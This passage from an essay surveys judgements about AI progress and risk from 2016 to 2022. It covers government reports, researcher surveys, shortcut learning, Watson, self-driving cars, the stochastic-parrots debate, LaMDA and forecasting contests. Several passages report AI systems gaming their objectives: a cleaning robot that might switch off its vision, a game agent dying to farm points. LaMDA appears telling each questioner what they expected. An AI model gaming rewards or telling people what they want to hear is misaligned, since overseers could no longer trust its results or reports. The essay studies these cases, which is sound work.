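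This argument is sound but incomplete. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that the Council described, gives the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so might switch off its own vision. Solving that problem would help with both ordinary robots and much more capable machines. But someone who thinks superintelligence may arrive within 20 years has reason to spend far more on controlling it than someone who expects it in 200, and the Council did not say how much to spend.

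The Council also rejected the "common misconception that complex algorithms always do what their designers choose", a belief Arthur Samuel had defended against Norbert Wiener in 1960. In one of its examples, a program learns to detect false names and finds that a first name nobody else has is often invented. It then wrongly flags members of a small ethnic group, whose names are rare only because the group is small, even though no designer intended this. According to MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, the US Chamber of Commerce had taken much the opposite view, telling the White House that AI "operates within the parameters that humans permit" and that fears of rogue AI assumed machines could become sentient.

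MIRI, a Californian institute that studies risks from superintelligence, considered the White House report very promising. Others thought it too timid. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, objected to the report's comparison of AI with mobile computing. He also suspected, without offering evidence, that its writers knew better but did not want to alarm the public.

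### What AI researchers expected

The Council presented its view that General AI was "very unlikely" by 2036 as the consensus of experts in industry, but half of the AI researchers in a survey it cited thought General AI at least 50% likely by 2040. The Council had good reason to distrust such surveys, since most of 95 forecasts made between 1950 and 2012 had placed General AI about 20 years ahead. But if General AI can't be forecast reliably, nobody can be confident that it is far away.

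In the largest survey of the period, conducted in 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues questioned 352 machine-learning researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years, and a 10% chance within nine. These dates are a poor guide to policy because they changed with the wording of the question. When it was about automating all jobs instead of all tasks, the 50% date moved to about 120 years away, although the two events are nearly the same.

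The median researcher surveyed gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of such machines would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. Nearly half wanted society to give research on AI's risks a higher priority, and only 12% wanted a lower one. Many evidently wanted more of this research even though they thought the machines were decades away.

Oren Etzioni, who had served on both the AAAI and Stanford panels, drew the opposite conclusion from a smaller survey. He asked AAAI fellows when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who responded, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni treated anything over 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and wrote that few experts believed AI was a threat to humanity.

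Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who considers superintelligence a serious danger, was one of the respondents who chose "more than 25 years." In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Etzioni had not asked respondents about threats. Bostrom had asked, and more than half of the highly cited researchers who answered him gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly. Dafoe and Russell added that by Etzioni's reasoning, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

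### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, gave the best-known argument against working on the problem early. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, a 2015 interview, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Overpopulation might be a terrible problem there in hundreds of years, he said, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now".

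Ng thought human-level AI was far off and would need very different methods, for two reasons. He saw no path from the software he built to sentience. He also noted that translation programs had been trained on nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, far more than any person could read, yet translated much worse than people. He concluded that people must learn differently. If he was right, a safety researcher in 2015 would be designing controls for a machine whose workings nobody knew, and most of that effort might be wasted.

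Ng also said that hype about evil AI was helping to hide the more serious issue of lost jobs, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017). Hoes and Gilardi later tested a similar claim in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States. They reported in 2025 that reading about AI as a threat to human existence did not reduce people's concern about its immediate harms.

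Russell replied to the Mars comparison in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019). He argued that when to start work on a problem depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. He also thought Ng had chosen the wrong comparison, because nobody was trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies were spending heavily to make AI more capable. He compared this effort to a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

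The asteroid comparison works against the claim that a distant problem can wait, but not against Ng's claim that nobody could do useful work yet, because astronomers already know what an asteroid is. The better answer to Ng is that useful work already existed. Bostrom's institute told the White House about four research topics it considered ready to start, including how to stop a learning system from resisting interruption. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human judgements of which of two attempts looked better. They did this partly for safety, because nobody could write down a formula for a good backflip. Companies later trained chatbots with a version of this method.

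Ng spoke of software turning evil and becoming sentient, but Dafoe and Russell were worried about a capable machine with a badly chosen goal, as Wiener had been in 1960. Russell overstated part of his case when he took the Stanford panel to mean that human-level AI was impossible. The panel had written that no race of robots like those in films was "probably even possible". Russell was right that it had given no evidence.

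### "Curve fitting" and clever shortcuts

The computer scientist Judea Pearl had a more precise reason for his low opinion of deep learning. In Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), he said that its achievements all "amount to just fitting a curve to data", though he was impressed that this had solved so many problems. His description is accurate for most systems of the time. Drawing a straight line through points on a graph means choosing two numbers, the line's slope and its height. Training a neural network also means choosing numbers that make a formula fit the data, but there may be millions of them.

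Judea Pearl argued that curve fitting alone cannot discover causes. Pearl and Mackenzie (2018) use the example of a rooster that crows at sunrise. A program can learn from records of many mornings that P(sunrise | crow), the probability of sunrise given a crow, is high. To determine whether the crow causes the sunrise, it needs P(sunrise | do(no crow)), the probability of sunrise if someone silences the rooster. It can't calculate this from the records alone, because they would look the same whichever event caused the other. It needs either an experiment or some assumption about what causes what.

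This is a proven limit on learning from passive observation, but not every AI system learns that way. AlphaGo improved by making moves and seeing what followed, which is a kind of experiment. A program that reads text can learn from reports of experiments people have done.

Knowing that a system only finds correlations can also lead people to take more care. In the 1990s, researchers trained several programs to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. One program learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk, which was true only because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that followed this rule would have sent them home without the care that kept them alive. The neural network was the most accurate of the programs, but the researchers judged it too risky to use because it might contain similar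 rules that nobody could see.

Other studies found that programs had passed tests in ways the tests' designers never intended. The Gradient's *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* (2019) compares such programs to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its handler's unconscious movements. Its main example is Niven and Kao's study of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Given a claim and a reason, BERT had to choose which of two possible background facts made the reason support the claim. For example, "people can choose not to use Google" supports the claim that Google is not a harmful monopoly only if other search engines don't redirect to Google.

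BERT chose the correct answer 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Niven and Kao then removed the claim and the reason, which made the question impossible to answer by reasoning, and BERT still scored 71%. Words such as "not" appeared more often in the right answers than in the wrong ones, and BERT had learned this. When the researchers rebalanced the test so that these words gave no clue, BERT's score fell to chance, and they concluded that the original result was meaningless.

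Image programs did similar things. One that supposedly recognised criminals' faces had learned to detect smiles. In 2018, Zech and colleagues found that a network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays could identify almost perfectly which hospital system an image came from. Pneumonia was much more common at one hospital than another, so identifying the source helped the network score well. It often did worse on images from hospitals that were not in its training data.

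These experiments are the best evidence for the sceptics of the period, because they changed the test and measured the effect. They show that a high score can greatly exaggerate a system's ability, but they apply to particular systems and tests, and BERT's failure is little evidence about later models. They also don't show that the systems were safe. A game-playing program in The Gradient's article learned to die at the end of the first level, because repeating that level earned more points than attempting the second. This was also a shortcut, and Samuel had taken precautions against the same kind of failure in his checkers program in 1959.

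### How the advice of 2016 held up

The two reports were right that AI posed no imminent threat to humanity in 2016. AlphaGo could only play Go, and the Stanford panel described the other systems of the time fairly. The forecast of "very unlikely" within 20 years was more confident than the surveys justified, and the "probably even possible" claim had no support.

The panel's statement that each application needs years of specialised work was soon out of date. Researchers had told the Council that General AI might be approaching if a single method replaced many separate ones, or if a program that had learned one task could then easily learn others. The Council's example was a system trained to translate English into Spanish that could quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. By 2023, one language model could do all of these and also write software.

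In an interview with *Wired* that MIRI quotes, President Obama said that if general intelligence developed over three to five decades, later generations would see it coming and work out what to do. The Council's most valuable recommendation was therefore to watch for milestones. A new administration took office three months later, and there is little sign that anyone kept the list of milestones up to date.

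It is harder to say whether the low estimates reduced attention to safety. The Council's report is better evidence of such an effect than anything from earlier decades, because in it a government gives its view of AI as a reason for leaving a risk largely out of policy. But the Council also believed that taking the risk seriously would have led to nearly the same policies. Some work on nearer risks did follow. The Pentagon's research agency started a programme on the safety of learning systems in 2017, though the National Science Foundation had no dedicated programme until 2023. By then, governments were also drafting rules for general-purpose models.

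### Watson and the radiologists

Others in the same decade expected far too much of AI. IBM's Watson beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and IBM began to adapt it for medicine. In 2013 an executive at WellPoint, an insurer working with IBM, said Watson diagnosed lung cancer correctly 90% of the time, compared with 50% for doctors. IBM then sold hospitals Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, and promoted it as a way to draw on far more medical literature than any doctor could read.

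The medical news site STAT reported in 2017 and 2018 that the recommendations mainly reflected the preferences of doctors at one New York hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering. The doctors had trained the system on small numbers of invented patients, from 635 for lung cancer to 106 for ovarian cancer. In one test, a man with lung cancer was bleeding severely, and the system recommended a drug that can cause serious bleeding. The hospital said this patient was also hypothetical.

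Hospitals in several countries bought IBM's Watson for Oncology, but their doctors did not always follow its recommendations. A Florida doctor told IBM that his hospital had bought it for marketing and could not use it for most cases. A Danish hospital dropped it after finding that its doctors agreed with only about a third of the recommendations. At a hospital in Bangalore, doctors and Watson agreed on 93% of breast cancer cases, though this does not show that either chose the best treatment. MD Anderson, another American hospital, spent $62 million on a separate Watson project and shelved it. Nobody has shown that Watson for Oncology harmed a patient. The known losses were limited to money and time, probably because doctors could judge the advice for themselves.

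In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it completely obvious that within five years deep learning would do better than radiologists, though it might take ten. Programs did become very good at many particular tasks. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists using AI found 29% more breast cancers than the usual pairs of radiologists, with 44% less reading work. But radiologists also decide which scans to do, compare them with a patient's history and talk to other doctors. The Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

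Medical schools did not take his advice, but some students may have. In a Canadian survey published in 2019, about a sixth of the medical students who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice said that anxiety about AI had put them off. The survey did not track which specialty they later entered. If many students had acted on such fears, radiology would have been short of doctors.

### Self-driving cars

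The Stanford panel was cautious about general AI but too optimistic about cars. It wrote that "autonomous transportation will soon be commonplace" and cited a forecast that people would widely adopt self-driving cars by 2020. Sergey Brin of Google had said in 2012 that ordinary people would have them within five years. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

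None of this happened on time. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to other cities. According to its own published comparisons, its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. A car that handles ordinary traffic well may still fail in rare situations, and the White House report had explained why these are hard for machine learning. To be as safe as a person, a car has to handle a great many kinds of rare event, most of which may never appear in its training data.

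The deaths came mostly from cars that still needed a human driver. Tesla's Autopilot could steer and control speed, but the driver had to keep watching the road. In May 2016 a man in Florida died when his Tesla drove into the side of a lorry that was crossing the highway. In the 37 minutes he used Autopilot on that trip, the car detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds. The National Transportation Safety Board attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's "inattention due to overreliance on vehicle automation". The Stanford panel had warned that as people grew more confident in such cars, they would probably watch the road less and be less reliable when they had to take over.

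The driver may have trusted Autopilot because it had usually worked, as students trust calculators, or because of how Tesla presented it. In 2019 an American insurers' institute tested the effect of names alone by asking about 2,000 drivers about five driver-assistance systems, identified by name but not by manufacturer. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with at most 33% for any other name. The respondents had only the names to go on, so the difference can't have come from how well the cars drove. The name misled people about when they could let go of the wheel, much as Drew McDermott had warned in 1976 that flattering names would mislead programmers.

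## "Stochastic parrots" and the underestimates of 2020–2022

BERT, the Google model that had passed a reasoning test by picking up on words such as "not", had about 340 million weights. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, had 175 billion. Both learned by predicting words in very large collections of text, but GPT-3 could also translate, answer questions and write passable news stories, often after only a few examples of the task. Researchers argued about whether this amounted to understanding. The linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington and her colleagues wrote two influential sceptical papers. In the same years, forecasters began to predict how well such models would score on particular tests, so for once the extent to which people misjudged what came next can be measured.

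### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) They objected to researchers and journalists who wrote that BERT "understands" language. Their argument has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language.
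2. A language model's training data contains only expressions, which they call "form".
3. Nobody can learn a relation from examples of only one side of it.

It follows that a language model can't learn meaning, however much text its makers give it.

Bender and Koller stated the first premise mathematically. Let E be the set of expressions and I the set of communicative intents, which are the things people want to achieve by speaking. Meaning is a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i). One pair joins "Open the window!" to the speaker's wish that the listener open a window. Understanding an expression means working out i from e, and the training data contains many e's but no i's.

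Bender and Koller illustrated this with a story about two people, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is extremely good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but it gets by with "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say in reply to similar messages. Then a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would have no useful answer, and that A would see through the deception if she survived long enough.

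In the story, A mistakenly trusts the remark about the catapult because she assumes that someone meant it. Bender and Koller compared this to people's attachment to ELIZA.

### How well the argument holds up

The first premise is a reasonable definition, and the second was true of GPT-3. The third is doubtful, because one side of a relation can carry a lot of information about the other. People write about coconuts to describe them, so their sentences reflect the facts. A reader who had never seen a coconut could learn from text that it is hard, heavy and grows on palm trees, which is much of what one needs to know to fire it from a catapult.

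*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) supports this reply with evidence that a simple linear transformation can closely align the representations one model learns from text with those another learns from pictures. If so, text preserves much of the structure of the world it describes, though a learner might still need some contact with coconuts to connect the word to the thing.

*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) objects to treating "understanding" as a single thing. It holds that text is enough for structural knowledge, but that acting in the world also requires motor skills and a way to connect them to words. The paper also questions the octopus story, arguing that an animal that joins a conversation out of loneliness must already have some idea of what communication is.

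Bender and Koller also cited evidence from child development. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and babies learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart when a person in the room spoke them but not when they heard a recording. This suggests that children need interaction to learn a language. It is weak evidence about machines, which learn in a different way and from far more words than any child hears.

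Bender and Koller also predicted that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". In an appendix, they had GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, complete the phrase "Three plus five equals" five times. It produced seven, six, ten and five, and once no number. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM" (language model).

This was already wrong when they presented the paper in July 2020. OpenAI had reported in May that GPT-3, given a few examples, added two-digit numbers correctly every time and three-digit numbers about 80% of the time. Bender and Koller had assumed that the octopus could keep up its deception only by memorising infinitely many replies. But OpenAI searched GPT-3's training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so the model can't have memorised most of the answers.

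Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, takes the octopus to stand for large language models in general, including GPT-4. Bender and Koller made a narrower claim, which exempted systems whose training data links text to something else, such as photographs or labels showing whether one sentence follows from another. They also accepted that a model might learn some of the meaning of computer code from unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with the correct outputs. Today's chatbots have had further training (post-training) on instructions, human preferences or tasks with checkable answers, and many also process images. Their ability to give sensible advice about bears therefore doesn't refute an argument about systems trained on text alone.

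Bender and Koller also considered translation systems that learn from separate collections of text in two languages, with no paired sentences. They wrote that if these systems became accurate, it would follow that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. This is consistent, but it means a system may lack "meaning" in their sense and still translate accurately. A user can therefore learn very little from their conclusion about which jobs a system can do.

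### The parrot paper and its list of harms

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major of the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had jointly led Google's team on the ethics of AI. Mitchell is listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". "Stochastic" means involving chance. The paper describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to how likely the forms are to occur together, "without any reference to meaning".

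The definition takes up one sentence of a paper that is mostly about risk. The paper, subtitled "Can Language Models Be Too Big?", begins with the environmental harm from making them. It cites an estimate that one training procedure, which included an automatic search for the best network design, had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. That estimate was much too high. A team at Google later calculated that the search had emitted about 3.2 tonnes. Bender and colleagues also asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, which rising seas may largely submerge by 2100, to bear the environmental harm from English models when nobody was building similar ones for their language, Dhivehi.

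A second group of harms came from the training data. GPT-2's training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and 67% of the site's American users were men and 64% were under 30. A filter for another model's training data removed every page containing any of about 400 words, most of them sexual. Bender and colleagues pointed out that this would also remove pages by and for gay and transgender people. They worried that models would repeat and amplify the prejudices that remained, and that later models would learn from their output.

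They also warned about trust. In one example, researchers asked GPT-3 who led the Russian mercenary company Wagner. It named Dmitry Utkin and added a detailed biography, including a seat in the Russian parliament that he never held. The true and false parts of the answer are written in the same style. Extremists could use such text to fill a message board with imaginary sympathisers. Bender and colleagues also cited the Palestinian worker whom Israeli police arrested over a mistranslated "good morning", and expected more fluent systems to make translation errors harder to spot.

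Most of these harms don't depend on the parrot description. A model that understood every word could still use a lot of energy, repeat prejudices and reveal personal information from its training data. The description matters most for the warning about trust. If a system produces likely words without regard to whether they are true, people should check what it tells them.

Bender and colleagues had a low opinion of language models but, like Weizenbaum with ELIZA, argued that the models' limits made them dangerous. They asked developers to document their training data and to collect only as much as they could document. They also recommended "pre-mortems", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why, and suggested marking machine-written text so that others could detect it.

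"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" does seem to have underrated one risk because of its low estimate of what language models could do. It said that people might ask a model for "dangerous knowledge", such as advice on tax avoidance, but would know that the answers were not credible and would use them only as clues for further searching. Later models gave much more reliable answers, and their makers now try to stop them from helping people to build weapons.

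The paper also went beyond its evidence in stating that "no actual language understanding is taking place" in such systems. It supported this partly with Niven and Kao's study of BERT, which provided little evidence about other models. The paper's claim that a model's text is not based on "any model of the world" is partly empirical, and researchers have since tested it by looking inside language models.

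### Gebru's departure from Google

The paper became famous before it was published. In November 2020 a Google manager told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. She set conditions, including being told who had objected to the paper, and wrote that if Google refused she would agree a date to leave. On 2 December the company replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says Google fired her. Google's head of AI told staff that the paper had ignored recent research on making models more efficient and less biased. Bender's web page of press coverage, *Stochastic Parrots*, includes articles from 3 and 4 December, three months before the conference where the paper was due to appear.

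Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021. She had been searching her email for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru, and Google accused her of copying confidential documents.

The objection about missing research had some merit, as the carbon figure shows, but a company does not normally part with the leader of a research team over gaps in a literature review. Google was also investing heavily in large language models, so it had an interest in how its employees described them. Its motives remain disputed, but the conflict brought the paper's warnings far more attention than they would otherwise have had. *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025) reports that the paper had been cited more than 8,000 times, though no major laboratory stopped building larger models because of it.

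### How the phrase outgrew the paper

In *Stochastic Parrots*, a May 2026 essay, Bender describes how she followed the phrase on social media, at first out of a linguist's interest in a new coinage. Early on, most people who used it were referring to the paper. Then people who had read the paper began to call language models stochastic parrots, and eventually the phrase spread to people who knew it only as a name for the models. In January 2024 the American Dialect Society chose it as the AI-related word of the year. Bender has objected to others taking it as an insult or a way to play down the systems, which she says she did not intend.

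Mitchell (2026), in *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot*, explains that the phrase was meant to expose the mistake of concluding that a language model is intelligent because it writes fluently. People make this mistake because they associate fluent language with intelligence. Mitchell is right that the conclusion doesn't follow, but many people who repeated the phrase used it as if it proved that the models were unintelligent, which doesn't follow either.

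The authors' complaint is fair about danger. People who said "it's only a stochastic parrot" to dismiss warnings in later arguments over regulation were using the phrase against the paper's purpose. The complaint is less convincing about ability. "Parrot", as in Turing's "parrot fashion", suggests repetition without understanding, and the paper said outright that the models understood nothing. A reader who took the phrase as a low estimate of what language models could do had not misread it. Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, was still analysing the original passage line by line in October 2026, and called the analogy "increasingly contested".

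### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In June 2022 *The Washington Post* reported that a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, believed the company's conversational language model, LaMDA, was sentient, meaning that it had feelings and experiences. Lemoine had been testing whether LaMDA would produce hateful or discriminatory language. He came to think of it as a person, presented his case to Google's managers and invited a lawyer to represent it. Google put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules and dismissed him in July. The company said its ethicists and engineers had reviewed his evidence and found that it did not support his claim.

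Lemoine published a conversation as proof that LaMDA was sentient. In it, LaMDA wrote of a deep fear of being turned off. But he had told LaMDA that he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and had asked whether this was true. LaMDA answered "Absolutely" and stated that it was a person. When the *Post*'s reporter asked whether it thought of itself as a person, it answered no. Lemoine said it had given her the answer she wanted, because she had never treated it as a person.

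That explanation undermines Lemoine's evidence. If LaMDA gave the answers a questioner seemed to expect, its agreement with Lemoine showed only what he expected. A model trained on human writing, which includes many stories about machines that fear death, could produce sentences about fearing death whether or not it felt anything. No accepted test for sentience exists, so Google couldn't prove that LaMDA felt nothing, but the conversation gave no good reason to think it felt anything. Lemoine also said he based his belief on his religion, not on science.

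The incident was a strong case of the ELIZA effect, and it happened to someone whose job was to test the system, whereas Weizenbaum's secretary had been a casual user. Gebru and Mitchell wrote in the *Post* a few days later that they had warned Google this could happen. They thought the debate over sentience was drawing attention away from the harm such systems could do and from the companies responsible for it. The parrot paper's warning about trust had come true within 15 months of publication, though its estimate of what the models could do was already beginning to look too low.

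### Bowman's complaint about underclaiming

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), Samuel Bowman, who worked on language processing at New York University, argued that researchers trying to correct hype had gone too far. He used "underclaiming" for research statements that make AI systems look weaker than the evidence shows. He accepted that hype was a serious problem and might well be worse in the press and in companies' publicity. His examples came from research papers, where readers expect more care.

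One of them concerned a well-known 2017 experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang. They took a reading test in which a system answers questions about a paragraph, and added a distracting sentence to each paragraph. If the question was about the age of a quarterback in one Super Bowl, the extra sentence might mention a different quarterback's shirt number in another game. People were rarely fooled, but the best system's score fell from 81 to 39 out of 100. Years later, researchers were still citing this result as a fact about neural networks in general. A prize-winning 2020 paper used it to support a statement about "current deep learning systems", though by then a model from 2019 had scored 69 on the same distracting paragraphs. Bowman argued that nobody had shown that the newest systems still failed in the same way.

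The delay was common. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers on the weaknesses of language models from a 2021 conference. None of them studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT, which dated from 2018. A reader of this research would compare the successes of the newest systems with the failures of much older ones. On one test of common sense, which asks what a pronoun refers to, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa got 96% right. DeBERTa works so much like BERT that researchers could usually have run the same analysis on it without changes.

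Bowman's third case was Bender and Koller's octopus argument. He found it convincing under some definitions of "meaning", but said it makes no prediction about tasks that take place entirely in text. A translation program could build a detailed internal model of the world from text, use it to interpret every sentence, and still lack "meaning" in this sense. Yet one paper cited Bender and Koller as if they had found that models succeed by exploiting biased patterns in the data. Another cited their argument that learning meaning from form is impossible, then proposed a technical adjustment to training to help with the problem. If the argument is right, no such adjustment can help while the training data is only text.

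He also criticised test sets that consist only of questions a particular model gets wrong. That model scores zero by design, and similar models do badly too. Someone could build such a test against a careful person, because people disagree about some answers, so a low score shows very little about ability. Bowman noted that "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" had relied partly on a related kind of test when it stated that no understanding was taking place.

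Bowman, in *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, a later talk, gives three reasons why underclaiming is dangerous:

- It damages the field as a science, because researchers accept claims without good evidence.
- It weakens warnings about present harms. A company that can see its system working has little reason to trust researchers who insist that it doesn't, and may then ignore them when they correctly point out that it discriminates.
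- It leaves people unprepared for better systems. Mass surveillance, sudden unemployment and possible catastrophes all depend on the technology working well, and the technical and political preparations have to start long before then.

Bowman's second reason is a good reply to anyone tempted to exaggerate a system's faults to keep it out of use. But it is a plausible prediction rather than a finding, since he gave no example of a company ignoring a sound warning because of an earlier exaggeration. The third reason is also a plausible prediction. He showed that false or outdated claims were circulating, and he pointed out that researchers studying long-term risks from AI had little contact with those studying language processing, but he didn't show that the claims had caused the lack of contact.

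He proposed that anyone who reports a model's failure should state which model it was, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether someone had designed the test to trick it. Following this rule takes almost no effort and would have prevented most of the errors he described.

### Career incentives

When Bowman shared a draft of the paper in 2021, one reader agreed with his criticism of the individual papers but not with his diagnosis. The reader pointed out that academics in many fields play down existing methods, including fields that never had hype to correct. Someone who has invented a new method wants to make the old one look as bad as possible and to show that the new one solves a problem nobody else has solved. Academics are also often careless about citations, so even retracted papers keep collecting them for years.

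This explains several of Bowman's cases better than his own account does. The paper that proposed an adjustment to training had to show a flaw that the adjustment would fix. Its authors are unlikely to have wanted to dampen enthusiasm for language models, since they were offering a better one. Another reader added the example of a system that judged ethical questions. Its makers had compared its 91% accuracy with 52% for GPT-3, about the level of chance. GPT-3 reached roughly 84% once they gave it a suitable prompt and some examples.

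Bowman largely agreed. He wrote that an earlier draft had discussed such motives, but that he had chosen the more charitable explanation partly to avoid losing the readers he was criticising. He added that a growing share of researchers now analysed models instead of building them, and had less to gain from making old systems look bad. He also said openly that his main purpose was to introduce his colleagues to concerns about catastrophic risk. That gave him a reason to emphasise underclaiming, though the scores and dates he cited are easy to check.

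If career incentives are the main cause, researchers wrote many of the low estimates of AI in their papers to promote other systems, not as considered opinions about what machines can do. These estimates could still mislead anyone who read them as evidence.

### What language researchers believed in 2022

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 480 people in the field, which Bowman helped organise in May and June of that year. Respondents split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense", with 51% agreeing that it could. They were judging what was possible in principle, so the answers don't show how many thought GPT-3 already understood anything.

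Of the respondents, 36% agreed that decisions made by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Some who disagreed commented that they would have accepted a milder wording. The 36% was a large minority for a field in which, according to Bowman, such risks rarely came up in published research. The respondents were volunteers and made up perhaps a twentieth of the field's active researchers, so the share across the whole field could be noticeably higher or lower.

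Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to predict each other's answers. Only 17% thought that scaling up existing methods would solve practically any important problem in the field, but on average respondents expected 47% to think so. A researcher who believes that half the field overestimates what scaling can do has a reason to stress failures. This fits Bowman's explanation of underclaiming, although Michael and colleagues didn't ask about motives.

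### Forecasts and results

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, arranged a contest in which forecasters competed for prize money by predicting the best scores on four tests in June 2022 and each of the following three years. One test, MATH, consists of problems from school mathematics competitions. A doctoral student in computer science who did not especially like mathematics had scored 40% on it, and the best model 6.9%. Another, MMLU, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics. The other two tested the recognition of actions in short videos, and the recognition of objects in pictures that someone has altered slightly to fool the program. The first year's results were as follows:

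| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Best actual score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters had expected MATH scores of 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, so progress they thought would take four years took less than one. Steinhardt, who had helped create the test, found these forecasts surprisingly high when he first saw them. The test's creators had written that making models bigger would not be a practical way to master it.

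They were partly right. The score of 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google model that appeared days before the deadline. Minerva was very large, but Google had also trained it further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. It wrote out its reasoning step by step. Google had it solve each problem many times and took the most common answer. With one attempt at each problem, it scored 33.6%, still far above the forecast.

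The forecasters expected too much on the altered pictures. This test measures reliability when someone is trying to cause an error, which often matters more for safety than the average score. In that first year, ability grew faster than the forecasters expected and this kind of reliability grew more slowly, so a person who had simply raised every estimate of AI would have been wrong about reliability.

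The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran a larger tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included experts on AI and other risks, and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events. In 2025 the institute scored the questions whose answers were known by then. On average, the superforecasters had given a 9.3% probability to models scoring as high on MATH as they did, and 7.2% to the MMLU result. The experts had given 21.4% and 25%.

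Both groups' forecasts were less accurate for the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would perform at gold-medal level by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. Their median dates were 2035 and 2030, respectively. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025.

The participants overestimated progress in some climate technologies, such as making hydrogen with renewable electricity, so they were not pessimists about technology in general. They also had no obvious stake in calling language models parrots, and they were trying to be accurate. Slogans therefore can't be the whole explanation for the underestimates of these years. A simpler explanation is that forecasters usually extend past trends, and scores on a test like MATH had been almost flat before they rose.

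Participants in the tournament also estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. The superforecasters had underestimated AI's progress by more than the experts had, but the scoring gives little support for the idea that they had underestimated the danger too. The two groups were about equally accurate over all the questions, and the participants with the best short-term forecasts were about as worried about extinction as the rest.

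## Is a chatbot only predicting the next word? The evidence of 2022–2026

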